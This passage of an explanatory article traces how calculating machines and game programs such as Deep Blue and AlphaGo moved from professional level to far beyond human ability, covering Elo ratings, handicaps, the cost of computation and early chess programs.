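# How game-playing and calculating machines went from professional level to far beyond human ability

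## What counts as vastly superhuman, and how is the distance measured?

Machines have overtaken professionals at arithmetic, chess and the board game Go. Observatories and government offices once employed human computers, people who did calculations by hand or with a desk machine, but electronic machines took over that work in the middle of the twentieth century. Deep Blue, a chess machine built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Enough time has passed since then that all three cases can help show what happens after a machine matches professionals at a task.

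In all three cases, the machines kept improving until no person could compete with them on even terms. Their lead is harder to measure, partly because "superhuman" can mean several things, and partly because the usual scale for playing strength works worst where the gap is largest.

### Three claims in one word

A machine can be better than most professionals, better than the champion, or so far ahead that an even contest is hardly worth holding. AlphaGo's results over fifteen months give some evidence about each level. In October 2015 an early version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this was the first time a program had beaten a human professional at full-sized Go. But Fan Hui held only the second of nine professional ranks, so the match showed that the program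 could play at a professional level, not that it could beat most professionals. The 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was evidence that AlphaGo could beat the very best players, though Lee won one game. In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, and only that result begins to support the claim that an even contest was hardly worth holding.

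Writers often use "superhuman" for systems of very different strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, applies the word to both the early AlphaGo line and its successor, AlphaGo Zero. By the paper's ratings, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

*Professional level* here means the strength of people who earn a living at the task, from the weakest professional to the champion. *Superhuman* means better than the best living person under the same conditions. *Vastly superhuman* means so far ahead that the best person almost never wins on even terms and needs a large handicap for a fair contest.

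### Why strength has no natural zero

Four terms from game programming come up throughout. An *engine* is a program that chooses moves in a game. *Search* means working out possible sequences of future moves before choosing a move. An *evaluation function* is the part of an engine that estimates how good a position is without searching further. A *solved game* is one whose result under perfect play somebody has proved.

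In principle, search alone could solve chess or Go, since neither game involves hidden information or chance, but both have too many possible sequences of moves. A game with b legal moves per turn and a length of d turns has roughly b^d sequences. Silver and colleagues put b and d at about 35 and 80 for chess and about 250 and 150 for Go, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. Engines therefore search only part of the way and use the evaluation function to estimate the outcome from there.

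Nobody can directly measure how far an engine is from perfect play, because nobody knows what perfect play looks like in most positions. Its strength has to be estimated from its results against other players.

### The Elo scale

The standard way of turning results into numbers is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo developed for the United States Chess Federation. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, described it as a system in which rating differences convert into scoring probabilities and scoring percentages convert back into rating differences. In its usual modern form, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

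E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Every 400 rating points between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten, so a lead of 400 means 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), publishes a conversion table that follows Elo's original bell curve and differs slightly from this rule at the top end.

| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
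|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A player's rating changes when their results differ from the expected score. FIDE subtracts the expected score from the actual score and multiplies the difference by a factor K, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. Such a player gains 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and drops 7.6 for losing to them.

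Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. Elo compared his scale with those for temperature, where the size of a degree is arbitrary. But a thermometer has the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, and a rating list has none. The expected score also levels off as the rating gap grows. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* points out that even a lead of 500 or 600 points does not guarantee a win, and that over ten or twenty games the stronger player would probably give up a draw. Beyond that lead, large changes in strength make very small changes in score.

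Games between people with very different ratings are of little use for measuring their strength, and FIDE's rules reflect this. For players rated below 2650, any rating gap above 400 points counts as 400. Under FIDE's *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024), some fast games with a gap of 600 points or more no longer count toward ratings.

### A worked example

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself (*self-play*). DeepMind trained one version for three days and a larger one for 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day version at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. They rated AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui, at 3,144.

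They also played the 40-day copy against AlphaGo Master in a 100-game match, which it won 89–11. Turning the formula round gives the gap that a score implies:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.89, the ratio is 89/11, or about 8.09. Its logarithm is 0.908, which gives a gap of 363 points, compared with 351 in FIDE's table. The published ratings are 327 points apart, which corresponds to an expected score of about 87 out of 100.

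A difference of two games in a hundred is well within chance. Given sampling error alone, an 89–11 result is compatible with a true rating gap of anywhere from about 255 to 470 points. The conditions also differed, because the ratings came from a tournament played at five seconds a move and the match gave each side two hours. The formula printed in the paper won't reproduce this arithmetic, because it uses the exponential function where it needs a power of ten. Taken literally, it would turn a 200-point gap into a 62% chance of winning, while the paper gives 75%.

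The three-day copy beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The formula can't give a gap for that score because it would have to divide 100 by 0. FIDE calls the gap for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and assigns a notional 800 points. A clean sweep does give a lower limit, since 100 straight wins would happen less than one time in twenty if the true gap were under about 600 points. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against professionals puts it at least 500 points or so above its average opponent, with no upper limit.

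Short matches are even worse for measuring large gaps. Without draws, a ten-game match would end 10–0 about nine times in ten at a gap of 800 points and almost always at 1,600, so a 10–0 result would not show which gap separated the players.

### Ratings from different pools

Because only the differences between ratings matter, a rating is meaningful only among players connected by a chain of games. Two groups that never play each other can each have a consistent rating list, but the lists won't show which group is stronger. If a few games link the groups, the comparison between them depends entirely on those games.

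Relatively few games link the ratings of Go programs to those of people. Silver and colleagues included the ten games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The 4–1 score against Lee alone implies a lead of 241 rating points for AlphaGo, but with only five games, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a deficit of about 160 points to a lead of about 900. All ratings higher up the scale come from games between programs.

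The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) compares a rating of 3,700 for Ke Jie, then the best human player, with almost 5,200 for AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, that gap means Ke would win one game in more than 5,000. AlphaGo Zero was surely stronger, but the size of the gap calls for caution because it is an extrapolation, as the two never played each other.

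A Korean retrospective of 2021, which the Go writer John Fairbairn (2021) summarised on a discussion forum in *5-year retrospective of AI*, rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo at 3,831, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Ke Jie at 3,728 and AlphaGo Master at 3,665. DeepMind had put Master 1,119 points *above* AlphaGo Lee. The Korean order can't be right, because Master won all 60 of its games against top professionals and 11 of 100 against the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, while AlphaGo Lee won none against the weaker version. On the forum, lightvector, who wrote the leading open-source Go program KataGo, replied that Master's figure was "unambiguously wrong" and probably a typing error or similar slip. Fairbairn's post gives the Chinese professional Gu Zihao exactly the same rating of 3,665, which slightly supports that explanation.

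Whatever its cause, the mistake is easy to miss in the list. Fairbairn thought the numbers drew on a rating site for human professionals, while AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is DeepMind's figure, and nothing in the column shows that the sources differ. He concluded from the list that one person had already passed AlphaGo Lee. Lightvector also found that plausible, but because of how professionals had fared against comparable programs.

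Even within a single pool, a rating applies to a program on particular hardware with a particular thinking time. For example, AlphaGo Zero's neural network, choosing moves without search, was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program. The scale also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. Lightvector gives the counterexample of a program with a blind spot in one complicated opening. It would do badly against opponents who favor that opening and well against equally strong opponents who don't, so no single rating could describe both results.

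### Handicaps

Go and chess players have an older method, which is to give the weaker side a head start and increase it until the games become even. It suits large gaps because each game is more informative when the results are close to even. In DeepMind's 2016 tests, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, which hardly distinguishes one opponent from another. When its opponents began with four extra stones on the board, called *handicap stones*, AlphaGo won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

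The Elo value of a handicap stone varies, however. Among strong amateurs on the KGS Go server, Silver and colleagues equate one rank with about 230 Elo points, and players conventionally allow one stone per rank. At a conference in Wuzhen in May 2017, which Andy Okun covered for the American Go Association, DeepMind's David Silver said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three. By the ratings DeepMind published later that year, a stone was worth about 200 points between Fan and Lee and about 370 between Lee and Master. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, a forum member, pookpooi, calculated a similar figure of 366 from the conference chart and suggested that each stone is worth more Elo points as players get stronger. The figure of 200 between Fan and Lee doesn't fit that very well, since it is lower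 than the 230 for amateurs.

Silver warned that handicaps between programs may not carry over to people. The likely reason, according to the professionals at the conference, is that AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may waste them. The winning margin is a poor measure of strength for the same reason. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point that week, the smallest margin possible.

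*Komi*, the points given to the second player to make up for moving second, affects how much a handicap is worth. It was 7.5 points in AlphaGo's matches, and the half point rules out a tie. Players normally drop komi in handicap games, but pookpooi noted that the 2016 tests kept it, so AlphaGo's four stones in those tests were worth closer to three. The 2017 figures were for games without komi.

Chess has *piece odds*, where the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or a queen. Their value also shifts with the level of play, because stronger players waste less of the extra material. A grandmaster quoted in a message-board thread, *Chess: handicap by Elo*, put a knight at around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near international master, the title below grandmaster, and at perhaps 600 when the weaker player is rated near 1,800. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster with long experience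 of such games, wrote in *Human odds games* that much also depends on the time limit. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo* reports a fit to 405,460 computer games that makes a one-pawn advantage worth about 100 points. At that rate a knight, conventionally worth three pawns, would come to only 300. A conversion to rating points based on one kind of game evidently doesn't transfer to another, so odds results are best reported as the score a particular engine made against a particular person, with the missing piece and the time limit stated.

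### Errors, speed and cost

Some measures can compare players who never met, including dead champions. For example, analysts can run a chess player's moves through a stronger engine and average how much each move gave away, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The unit depends on the engine, since programs scale their evaluations differently. The engine also has to be stronger than the player, so this method can't measure the best engine.

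Speed is a poor guide to strength in games. According to figures Silver gave at Wuzhen, AlphaGo Lee examined about 100,000 moves a second, while Deep Blue examined 100 million, even though Go is the larger game. Power consumption is a more useful measure, because it can fall while strength rises. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the chips' rated power falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and then to a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. AlphaGo's playing-strength rating rose by about 2,000 points over the same two years.

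In arithmetic, the distance is measured mainly by speed and cost. There is no champion to beat or handicap to give, and any competent person can find the one right answer to a multiplication given time. A calculating machine can therefore surpass a human computer only by doing more operations per hour, at a lower cost per operation or with fewer errors. Unlike Elo ratings, these quantities have a natural zero, so "a thousand times faster" has a plain meaning that "a thousand Elo points stronger" lacks.

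## How did calculating machines overtake the people who calculated for a living?

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised workers like a factory to produce a huge set of logarithm and trigonometric tables. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators worked out starting values and prepared the sheets. Between 60 and 90 others filled in the sheets, which required only addition and subtraction.

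De Prony's method of differences works on sequences whose gaps follow a pattern. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time. So the next gap is 9 and the next square is 25, which a person can find without multiplying. Logarithms need more columns of differences, and the pattern slowly drifts, so the planners had to keep supplying new starting values.

Later employers split the work in much the same way. The Royal Observatory at Greenwich hired boys in the 1830s to fill in printed forms, and the Harvard College Observatory had a staff of women computers by the 1880s. In the Second World War the US Army employed well over a hundred people, mostly women, to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim for a given range and weather.

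### Human speed and human error

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) takes as his standard a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so two five-digit numbers need 25 small products and two ten-digit numbers need 100. At the same pace, multiplying two ten-digit numbers would take 320 seconds, or a little over five minutes.

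Exceptional people were faster, but not by much. Zacharias Dase, who gave calculating exhibitions across Europe in the 1840s, once multiplied two eight-digit numbers in his head in 54 seconds, nearly four times the standard pace. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers took him eight and three-quarter hours, roughly the standard pace. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought a skilled person with pencil and paper could have done the longer calculation in half the time.

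Errors were common even in careful work. William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, spent parts of more than 20 years calculating pi to 707 decimal places. He used a formula from 1706,

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

and worked out each arctangent from the series x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − … . For the first one alone he evaluated 506 terms to 709 places each, according to American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014). He produced new digits in the morning and checked them in the afternoon, as MacTutor's *William Shanks* describes.

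Shanks's first 527 decimals were right, and nearly everything after them was wrong. Nobody noticed until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi and got a different 528th digit. *American Scientist* traces the errors to at least four slips in the spring of 1853, all apparently clerical. The first probably came when Shanks lengthened a term whose digits repeat every 210 places. He only had to copy digits there, and he seems to have skipped a zero. Other records from the period also ended in wrong digits. Math Lair's *Chronology of Calculating π* lists five at the end of Dase's 205 and two at the end of Thomas Clausen's 250.

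### Desk machines

Blaise Pascal built a working adding machine in 1642, but for the next two centuries such machines were curiosities. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made fewer than 1,000 calculators by the 1870s. They made about 6,700 in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s.

Early calculating machines gave a useful but modest gain in speed. In 1909 the Burroughs company published a test in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Burroughs was selling the machines, so the true gain was probably no more than sixfold. Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator, which the US census used in 1890, processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test, about one every two seconds, but it could only count.

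By the 1940s an electric desk calculator could multiply two ten-digit numbers in 10 to 15 seconds, over 20 times as fast as a person with a pencil. But a very good abacus operator could still keep up. In November 1946, at a contest in Tokyo staged by the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal savings bureau, beat Private Thomas Wood 4–1. The Army had picked Wood as its most expert calculator operator in Japan.

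Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory* gives the results heat by heat, and they were closer than the score. Matsuzaki was far ahead in addition, taking about 75 seconds to add 50 numbers while Wood took about two minutes. In division they finished within 12 seconds of each other in every heat. Wood won at multiplication, though Kojima's table marks both men as defeated in the first multiplication heat, so at least one entry must be wrong. Each man got 40 of the 45 answers right across the separate subtraction, multiplication and division heats. Three days later in New York, a banking student with an abacus beat a machine operator by 40 seconds to 48, according to the International Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator*.

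Matsuzaki was not a typical abacus user. Nordhaus estimates that a holder of the lowest Japanese abacus licence is only about 10% faster than someone using pencil and paper, while a champion is about four and a half times as fast.

The addition heats show that the calculator did so badly because entering numbers took so long. Fifty numbers of three to six digits come to roughly 225 digits, so Wood was entering just under two digits a second. Even a machine that added instantly would hardly have helped, because he would still have had to read each number and press the keys. On an abacus, moving the beads enters a number and adds it at the same time. The machine did better at multiplication, where a few keystrokes set off many additions.

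The same limit held in professional work. Histories of the period usually say that calculating a shell trajectory took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. The job involved about 750 multiplications, which at 12 seconds each took only two and a half hours. The person calculating spent the other 17 or so hours adding, looking up air resistance in tables, copying intermediate results onto paper and keying them back in. With a pencil, 750 ten-digit multiplications would have taken over 60 hours, bringing the total to perhaps 80. So a machine that multiplied 25 times as fast made the whole job only about four times as fast.

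### Relays and vacuum tubes

To make calculation much faster, engineers had to build machines that could go from one step to the next without a person. The relay machines of about 1939 to 1944 were the first to do this. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and a few thousand of them can store numbers and carry out a sequence of steps from a punched tape. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, which combined relays with rotating mechanical counters, took up to six seconds to multiply two numbers. That was only about twice as fast as a desk calculator, but the machine stored intermediate results itself and could run all night.

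ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army and unveiled in February 1946, was just as independent and was also electronic. Its roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes switched current with no moving parts, thousands of times faster than a relay. It did 5,000 additions a second and multiplied two ten-digit numbers in about three thousandths of a second.

| | Ten-digit multiplication | One shell trajectory |
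|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper | about 5 minutes | perhaps 80 hours |
| Electric desk calculator | 10–15 seconds | about 20 hours |
| ENIAC | 0.003 seconds | about 30 seconds |

ENIAC could calculate a trajectory in 30 seconds, less than the shell's time in the air, while a person needed 20 hours. This comparison slightly overstates ENIAC's advantage, because its operators needed days to set up a new problem with cables and switches, and the Army already had an analog machine, the differential analyser, that could calculate a trajectory less precisely in about 15 minutes. But a firing table needed two to four thousand trajectories. Calculating 3,000 of them would take one person 60,000 hours, or 30 years of work, while ENIAC could do it in 25 hours.

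When Matsuzaki beat the "most up-to-date electric machine" in Tokyo, a machine that calculated trajectories 2,400 times as fast had already been running for most of a year.

### The price of a calculation

Nordhaus compared these machines and their successors on one scale, the number of standard calculations per second, set so that a person working by hand scores 1. For early machines, the score depends mostly on how long an addition and a multiplication took. For later ones, he used benchmark programs, which he linked one after another to the older measures.

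The cost of a calculation has two main parts. One is the yearly cost of owning the machine, for which Nordhaus assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use. The other is the cost of running it, including wages. For a person with a pencil it is nearly all wages. A million calculations at one a second take 278 hours, and at the low clerical wages of the time that came to $458 in 2006 prices, or about $1.65 an hour. These are the medians for each period:

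| Period | Speed (person = 1) | Cost of a million calculations, 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–79 | 75 million | 0.0006 |
| 1980–89 | 150 million | 0.00005 |
| 1990–99 | 40 billion | 0.00000002 |
| 2000–06 | 839 billion | 0.0000000001 |

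The published table lists $76.40 for the 1950s, but that must be a misprint, because the growth rates calculated from it only match a figure of 76 cents.

Calculating machines became far faster than people before they became far cheaper. The typical machine of the 1940s was 1,670 times as fast as a person, but its cost per calculation was lower by a factor of only about 18. The large cost advantage came in the 1950s.

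Nordhaus finds that the cost of calculation fell by only 0.6% a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. His best estimate is that the faster decline began in 1944, although the data can't separate that year from its neighbours. Over the next ten years the cost halved about every 18 months. After the war, it fell most slowly between 1975 and 1985, halving roughly every three years, and fastest in the following decade, halving every 11 months. The price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century, compared with 47% a year for computing in the six decades after the war.

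Estimates for the same machine from before 1945 differ by as much as a factor of three, and many early machines couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus had to assume that operators multiplied by repeated addition. A threefold error matters for the slow early period but hardly affects a total in the trillions. A greater worry is that the links between benchmarks might have drifted over the decades. To test this, his colleague Ray Fair ran plain arithmetic on a Dell desktop computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the linked scale.

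In Fair's test, the Dell did a trillion additions of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds, or about 3.2 billion a second. A person takes seven seconds to do one, so the machine was about 22 billion times as fast (3.2 billion × 7). A person working without a break would have needed about 220,000 years to finish the same job. The 410 billion figure is higher because the scale also takes into account faster multiplication, longer numbers and more memory.

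The cheapest machine of 2006 did a million calculations for about $0.00000000006, compared with $458 by hand. Nordhaus puts the ratio at 7.1 trillion. Measured in hours of labour instead of dollars, the ratio is 73 trillion. It is larger because wages have risen about tenfold since 1850, so hiring a person to calculate by hand would now cost far more than it did then.

### Supercomputers and pi since then

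LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the latest list from TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It entered in June 2026 and kept first place in November, with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. Nordhaus counts one such operation as roughly 475 of his manual units, which would make LineShine about 10²¹ times as fast as a person.

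That conversion looks about right. LineShine's operations use numbers of about 16 digits. A person would need nearly 14 minutes to multiply two of them, by the rule for long multiplication, and 22 seconds to add them, an average of about 420 seconds per operation. If everyone alive calculated by hand day and night, they would take about 4,000 years to match one second of LineShine's work.

The speed of the fastest computers is growing more slowly than it used to. Nordhaus calculated that the leading machine's speed rose by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, and it has risen by about 57% a year in the twenty years since. The November 2026 TOP500 list also had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. But the list leaves out machines whose owners don't submit a result, so it may understate what exists.

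Pi gives a longer record of a single task. Ferguson reached 808 places with a desk calculator in 1947. Two years later ENIAC calculated 2,037 in a little under three days, according to Math Lair, and by 1973 a computer could produce a million in less than a day. The current record is 314 trillion digits, which a team from the technology site StorageReview calculated on a single server between 31 July and 18 November 2025. The *Benchmark Validation File* (2025) from y-cruncher, the program they used, documents the calculation, and Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms the total. Over those 110 days the server averaged about 33 million digits a second, so it matched the length of Shanks's whole calculation every 21 microseconds.

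Shanks spent half of each day checking his work and still missed his errors. Software bugs and faulty hardware cause errors in machine calculations too, and a record set with y-cruncher must be independently checked before it is accepted. A formula that computes distant digits of pi without the earlier ones can now quickly confirm the final digits. For the previous record, of 300 trillion digits, the main calculation took 225 days and the check took about six hours.

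Some of this gain came from better methods rather than hardware. Shanks's main series yielded about 1.4 digits per term, while the formula behind the modern records yields about 14. Multiplication methods have changed even more. Long multiplication of two 314-trillion-digit numbers would need about 10²⁹ small products, which would take LineShine about 1,400 years at one product per operation. Mathematicians found much faster methods from 1960 onwards, and programs like y-cruncher depend on them.

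### What people did with cheaper calculation

Few of those digits of pi have any practical use. According to ScienceAlert, about 37 decimals are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe with an error smaller than the width of a hydrogen atom. In other fields, people used the extra calculation for work they had wanted to do but couldn't.

Nordhaus estimates how much machine calculation was available for each hour that Americans worked. In 1900 it was about a thousandth of what one person could do by hand. By the middle of the century it was about equal to what one person could do, and by 2005 it was about a trillion times that. The price of calculation fell, but people bought so much more of it that spending rose and it took a larger share of investment. Computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000.

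During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson used the equations for the motion of air to calculate how the weather over central Europe had changed over six hours on one day in 1910. The calculation took him about six weeks and gave a huge rise in pressure where the barometer had hardly moved, mainly because of imbalances in the starting data. In his 1922 book, he imagined a hall of 64,000 human computers working just fast enough to keep up with the world's weather.

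In 1950 a team that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann ran a simplified set of equations on ENIAC to forecast the weather. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, much of it spent handling punched cards. The computation only just kept pace with the weather, but regular computer forecasts followed within five years. In 2008 two researchers reran one of the ENIAC forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second.

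The value of calculation did not rise as much as its quantity. Nordhaus points out that when something becomes a trillion times cheaper, people start using it for tasks that are each worth very little. He also thinks his scale understates the progress in one respect, because much of what a modern computer does was impossible at any price in 1900, so there is no old cost to compare it with.

### What became of the occupation

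For more than half a century, the numbers of calculating machines and human computers grew together. A desk calculator needed an operator and made that operator more valuable. One of the largest groups of human computers ever assembled, the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, began in 1938 as a relief scheme for the unemployed and grew to about 450 people. Many of them worked with pencil and paper because the project had few machines.

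Electronic machines carried out the individual steps of a calculation without an operator, and the occupation of human computer faded over about two decades. Some human computers went on to program the new machines. The Army picked six of its human computers, all women, to program ENIAC. At the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which became part of NASA, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. Some distrust of the electronic machines remained in 1962, when the astronaut John Glenn asked Katherine Johnson, another Langley mathematician, to check the computer's figures on a desk calculator before his orbital flight.

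By the 1970s, "computer" almost always meant a machine. People kept learning the abacus after the jobs that required it had disappeared, but as a competitive pursuit and a minor school subject. Japanese pupils get about two hours of abacus lessons a year in the third and fourth grades, according to the NZ Herald.

### Does it matter that people wrote the rules?

Arithmetic may seem a poor example of machines overtaking people, because people specified every step the machines follow. The computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux suggests this is probably why nobody calls a calculator super-intelligent. He contrasts calculators with the program from which the best Go players learned moves nobody had known.

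He has a point that the machines' skill came from people. ENIAC could not improve on its programmers' instructions, so its history is no evidence that a machine can learn to do something better than its teachers. Mathematicians also devised the faster methods for pi and for multiplication.

Human computers, like ENIAC, followed rules written by other people. De Prony's adders had no say over the method, and the Army's staff worked from set procedures. The machines' eventual lead, by factors of billions and more, therefore came from speed, cost and reliability alone. Whether that carries over to work without exact rules is a separate question, but having the rules was clearly not always the hard part. Richardson published his rules for forecasting the weather in 1922, and forecasters waited three decades for a machine fast enough to use his approach.

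## How did chess programs get from master strength to beyond the world champion?

Chess programmers, like Richardson with the weather, had a method decades before they had machines fast enough to use it well. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published the outline that most chess programs have followed since: look some moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and work backwards to the best first move. A machine built this way first beat a world champion in a match 47 years later, and chess programs have kept improving in the 29 years since.

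### How a program chooses a move

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White then plays A, the move with the highest of those values. Move C would lead to +6 if Black blundered, but the method assumes that Black won't. This method, called *minimax*, works the same way at any depth, with White choosing the maximum on its turns and Black choosing the minimum on its turns.

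A program can get the same answer with less work. Once it has scored row A, White is sure of at least +1. The first reply to B gives −1, so B can't be worth more than that, and the program skips the other two replies. For C it has to score two replies, because the first gives +2, which is better than A's +1, and only the second, at 0, is worse. In total it scores six positions instead of nine. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two numbers the program keeps: alpha, the score White is already sure of, and beta, the equivalent for Black.

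Alpha-beta saves a lot of work in a deep search. At a depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), minimax scores all b^d positions, where b is the number of legal moves per turn. Alpha-beta scores only about 2 × b^(d/2) if it always tries the best move first. With 35 moves per turn and eight half-moves, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, alpha-beta takes about 15 milliseconds and minimax takes over three hours.

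No program can identify the best move before searching. The FAQ of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, explains that programs search to depth one, then two, then three, using the results of each round to decide which moves to try first in the next.

A program usually plays better when it searches deeper, because its evaluation function is only a rough guide. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A search of one half-move ends with White a pawn ahead. A search of two half-moves includes the recapture and ends with White eight pawns behind. A forced checkmate in five moves takes a search of nine half-moves to find, however good the evaluation function is. The computer scientist Dana Nau constructed artificial games in which searching deeper makes play worse, but chess doesn't behave like them.

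Modern engines also skip moves that merely look bad, which alpha-beta never does. According to the FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move at high depths. At that rate, a search of 50 half-moves covers roughly 640 million positions, while perfectly ordered alpha-beta alone would need to cover about 10³⁹. As a result, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

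### From beginner to grandmaster

In 1956 a program on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos beat a novice in 23 moves, on a small board without bishops. The first program to play the full game came in about 1957. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts its rating at around 800, the level of a human beginner, but the figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

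Chess programs are better documented starting with Mac Hack VI, which the MIT student Richard Greenblatt wrote in 1966. The next year it became the first program to win a game in a human tournament. By the end of 1968 it had a rating of 1529, about average for a United States Chess Federation player. A program from Northwestern University reached 1722 in 1976, and a later version reached 2040 in 1978.

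The American master title requires a rating of 2200. Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, passed that mark in 1981 when it won all five of its games in the Mississippi state championship. Belle, a machine that Bell Labs built with special chess circuits, had a rating of 2250 by 1983.

Programs first beat grandmasters in serious play in 1988. In September HiTech, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Arnold Denker 3½–½, though Denker was 74 and rated only 2300. Deep Thought, built by students at the same university, had a much more convincing result in November, when it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and shared first place in a tournament ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal.

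Despite these results, grandmasters were still ahead of the programs. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989. American grandmasters also outscored the programs in all six Harvard Cups, winning the last, in 1995, by 23½–12½. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague were closer. They matched equal numbers of programs and people, who ranged from local players to grandmasters. The people won 84–60 in 1992, tied 114–114 in 1994 and lost 162½–137½ in 1996.

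### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Several of Deep Thought's builders joined IBM and designed a successor, Deep Blue. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov in Philadelphia, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov won three of the next five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2.

IBM returned in May 1997 with a machine about twice as fast, a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips in each. One chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*), so all 480 could in theory have searched about a billion. The whole machine averaged about 200 million. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors, because the positions one processor can skip depend on what others have already found.

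Hsu, who designed the chips, treated speed as secondary. The team put much of its effort into the evaluation function, adding knowledge from chess books and correcting weaknesses seen in earlier computers.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, lost the second, drew the next three, and lost the last in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½. By the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 58 points, but six games are too few to distinguish that from zero. Kasparov objected to the conditions. He had seen none of the new machine's games, while IBM's team had studied his and could adjust the program between games. IBM declined another match. As AI Impacts warns, the result doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

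### The last serious matches

Later matches settled the question, though it took another nine years.

| Date | Match | Score, person first |
|---|---|---|
| October 1989 | Kasparov – Deep Thought | 2–0 |
| February 1996 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 4–2 |
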